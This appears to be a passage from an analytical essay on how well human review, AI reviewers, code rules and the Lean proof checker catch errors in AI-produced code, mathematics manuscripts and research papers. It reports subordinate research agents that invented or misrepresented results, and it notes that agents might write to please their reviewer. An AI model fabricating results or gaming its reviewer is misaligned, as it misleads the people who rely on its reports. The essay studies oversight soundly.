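He and colleagues studied a company where the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, even as people reviewed less. The researchers rightly take this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

A revert rate can fall while the number of reverts rises. Reverts per developer grew by a factor of 1.4, but pull requests per developer grew by a factor of 1.8. If a group of developers went from 1,000 pull requests with 20 reverts to 1,800 with 28, its revert rate would drop from 2.0% to 1.6%, but its users would face eight more changes bad enough to undo.

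Developers can also repair a bad change instead of reverting it. Bug-fix pull requests grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall, but He et al. couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old bugs or with new ones in AI-written code. They found that in the 14 days after merging an AI-written change, authors were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. That check would miss fixes made by a colleague or after the 14 days.

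Most importantly, someone has to notice a bug before anyone can revert it. If $b$ is the share of changes that are bad and $d$ is the share of those that someone detects and reverts, then

$$\text{revert rate} = b \times d$$

If 2% of changes are bad and half of them are detected, the rate of detected bad changes is 1%. If 4% are bad and only a quarter of them are detected, the rate is still 1%. People who read less of the code may well detect fewer of its bugs, so the rate can stay flat while the code gets worse.

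The company's experience also does not isolate the effect of removing human review, because over the same period AI review expanded, the models improved, and developers gained practice with the tools. Better AI reviewers could have made up for the lost human attention, or new bugs could have gone unnoticed without it. To find out, the company could have engineers closely examine a random sample of the changes that no person reviewed.

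### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

Mathematics has a stronger check in Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof mechanically. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

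Errors in the collection came to light within a day. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and affected two related ones. Lean would reject a step with the wrong sign, but readers of an ordinary prose proof can miss it several times, and the error can then spread to every paper that uses the result. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the mathematician Alex Townsend told reporters OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

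The review before publication missed the error, and accounts differ on who found it. OpenAI credits an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Infobae's later article, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), credits outside experts.

The withdrawals don't measure how much Lean improved the collection. The results with Lean proofs were probably easier to formalise, and perhaps less error-prone, from the start. The number of known errors also depends on how closely people have read each manuscript, and there are too many manuscripts for anyone to read them all. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist, looked at thirty in his area. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and just one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks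 some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. This matters more for results without Lean proofs, because thousands of attempts give a fallible reviewer many chances to accept a wrong proof that looks right. OpenAI itself had written in February, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), that for such research-level problems "correctness is hard to establish without expert review".

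OpenAI consulted an independent panel of mathematicians about how to publish the results, but the panel hasn't endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The consultation therefore doesn't count as a check on the proofs.

### Does the formal statement say what people meant?

Even when Lean accepts a proof, a person must compare the formal statement with the original question. Take the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2, such as 11 and 13. Suppose a model translates it as

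$$\forall n\; \exists p, q > n:\; p \text{ and } q \text{ are prime and } q - p \le 2$$

This statement means that beyond any number $n$ there are primes $p$ and $q$ that differ by at most 2. It resembles the conjecture but allows $p$ and $q$ to be the same prime, so it follows from the theorem that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would correctly accept the proof, and someone who read only the file's title might think the model had solved a problem that had been open for more than a century.

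Replacing $\le 2$ with $= 2$ corrects the statement. A mathematician could spot the error in a minute without reading the proof. Checking the statement of a harder problem takes longer, because it may depend on many definitions, and each one must also mean what mathematicians intend.

A Lean proof can also fail to match the proof in the written paper. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalisation and checking took another 17. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared the Lean proof with the written one and found that they don't correspond.

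People tend to confuse two tasks that a model can do with the proof checker Lean. In the easier one, someone has already translated the theorem into Lean correctly, and the model has to produce any proof that Lean accepts. In the harder one, the model has to translate the paper's written argument, including its definitions and intermediate steps. A model can complete the easier task by finding a different proof, so Lean's acceptance of that proof doesn't show whether the paper's argument is correct.

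The theorem may still be sound. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, someone who only wants the answer can rely on the Lean version, provided it states the theorem correctly. A mathematician who wants to learn the paper's method or reuse one of its intermediate results has no such assurance, because Lean may never have checked that part.

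Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities in every mathematical text. This doesn't rule out a person checking one statement, or a model translating many texts correctly. The actual mismatches they found are better evidence of how much care people need now.

A proof checker also can't judge whether a paper gives proper credit. In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an earlier release, people worked with a model to write up its results, and the same model then formalised each argument in Lean. OpenAI had said these problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Experts who knew the literature later told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

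OpenAI has since tried having people review a proof before releasing it. In late October it said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used throughout particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. It is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. This may prevent another hasty withdrawal, but until the proof is released, mathematicians outside the committee can't look for errors that the five might miss.

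### Two research papers that the experts rejected

Machine-learning research has no equivalent of Lean for judging whether a paper is good. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had researchers grade an AI agent's work on the central questions of their own unpublished papers. The two papers, both submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, were about controlling the personas that language models adopt and detecting when data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was built for. The agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful processors for each question.

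The graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the graders found the choice of data arbitrary and the conclusions unsupported. In one paper, the agent tried a few signals, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work.

The agents' own AI reviewer, which saw only the finished document and a conference review form, had rejected both papers throughout about fifteen rounds of revision. Many of its objections matched the experts', including those to the hand-picked data and to the general conclusion drawn from a few failed signals. But it mixed these with minor complaints and was milder overall, usually returning "weak reject" where the experts saw no case for acceptance.

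A reviewer that rejected every paper would have matched the model reviewer's apparent success, because both papers deserved rejection. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment therefore can't show whether the model recognises good work. They could test this by having it score the original human-written papers, preferably with others of varying quality, and comparing its scores with those of experts.

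The agents also used the reviews poorly. They responded to basic objections by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed a new approach. One of the outside AI review tools recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight, although the other reviewers disagreed.

Enforcing more of the rules in code would have helped in places. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, although the conference allows nine and the agents had instructions about length. A few lines of code could have counted the pages and blocked the submission. The researchers also required the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, but a second model could end this period early if it judged the exploration sufficient. One agent settled on its method after five hours. Code could have enforced the full 48 hours, though it couldn't have ensured that the agent used them well.

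Model review did catch some important errors. In five cases, a subordinate agent invented or misrepresented results, and the main agent, which had instructions to double-check, caught them each time. None of the false results reached the final papers. The researchers found these cases by analysing the logs, so the count leaves out any that both the main agent and the researchers missed.

The experts' verdicts are also open to question, because the experts knew that an AI had written the papers and had already chosen their own ways to answer the same questions. Human reviewers also often disagree with each other. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, they reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. This disagreement is a good reason to distrust a borderline score, but these papers scored near the bottom of the scale. A second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol on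 one of the questions also produced many of the same faults.

### Which layer caught the errors

| Case | Model's opinion | Code boundary | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | specialists and coordinator | file filters, size rules, time limits | engineers can override a block |
| 22 agent pairs | reviewer and developer agents | none that affects the false positive figure | people check about 10% of rejected findings |
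| Comfy | eight reviews and a judge | protected prompts, limit of ten findings | human reviewers read the code afterwards |
| *The Star Chamber* | panel of three models | fixed reply format | the developer decides |
| OpenAI's manuscripts | the written proofs and their translation into Lean | none reported | Lean for about 42% of main results, then mathematicians |
| Kirgis and colleagues | the agents' own reviewer and outside AI tools | spending limits and a deadline | authors of the original papers |

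No layer was best in every case. At Comfy, models caught a sorting bug in code that two people had approved. In mathematics, Lean could rule out faulty steps, but people had to notice the missing credit and the mismatch between the Navier–Stokes proofs. In the research experiment, a model identified many of the faults before the experts did, but it could not stop the work. A rule that let an agent submit only after its reviewer accepted would have prevented a submission in both cases, which would have been the right result. But the rule would also have given the agents a reason to write for the reviewer, which might have made the reviewer's verdicts less reliable.

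Neither the four code-review teams nor Kirgis and colleagues report removing one layer while keeping the others the same. Cloudflare could do this with little effort by planting known bugs in old merge requests and running the review with and without the coordinator. It could then measure how many real bugs the coordinator discards along with the false alarms, which it can't learn from 159,103 unlabelled findings.

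None of these layers catches every kind of fault. A correct change can still be a mistake, for example if it adds a service that duplicates an existing one. The system with 22 agent pairs tries to catch this by having two more agents debate whether a change is the right approach, but their verdict is still a model's opinion. Cloudflare's reviewers see only one change and the code around it, so they can't confirm that every other system that depends on a changed interface still works. If an AI reviewer approves a faulty change that no person reads, the first sign of the error may be a customer complaint.
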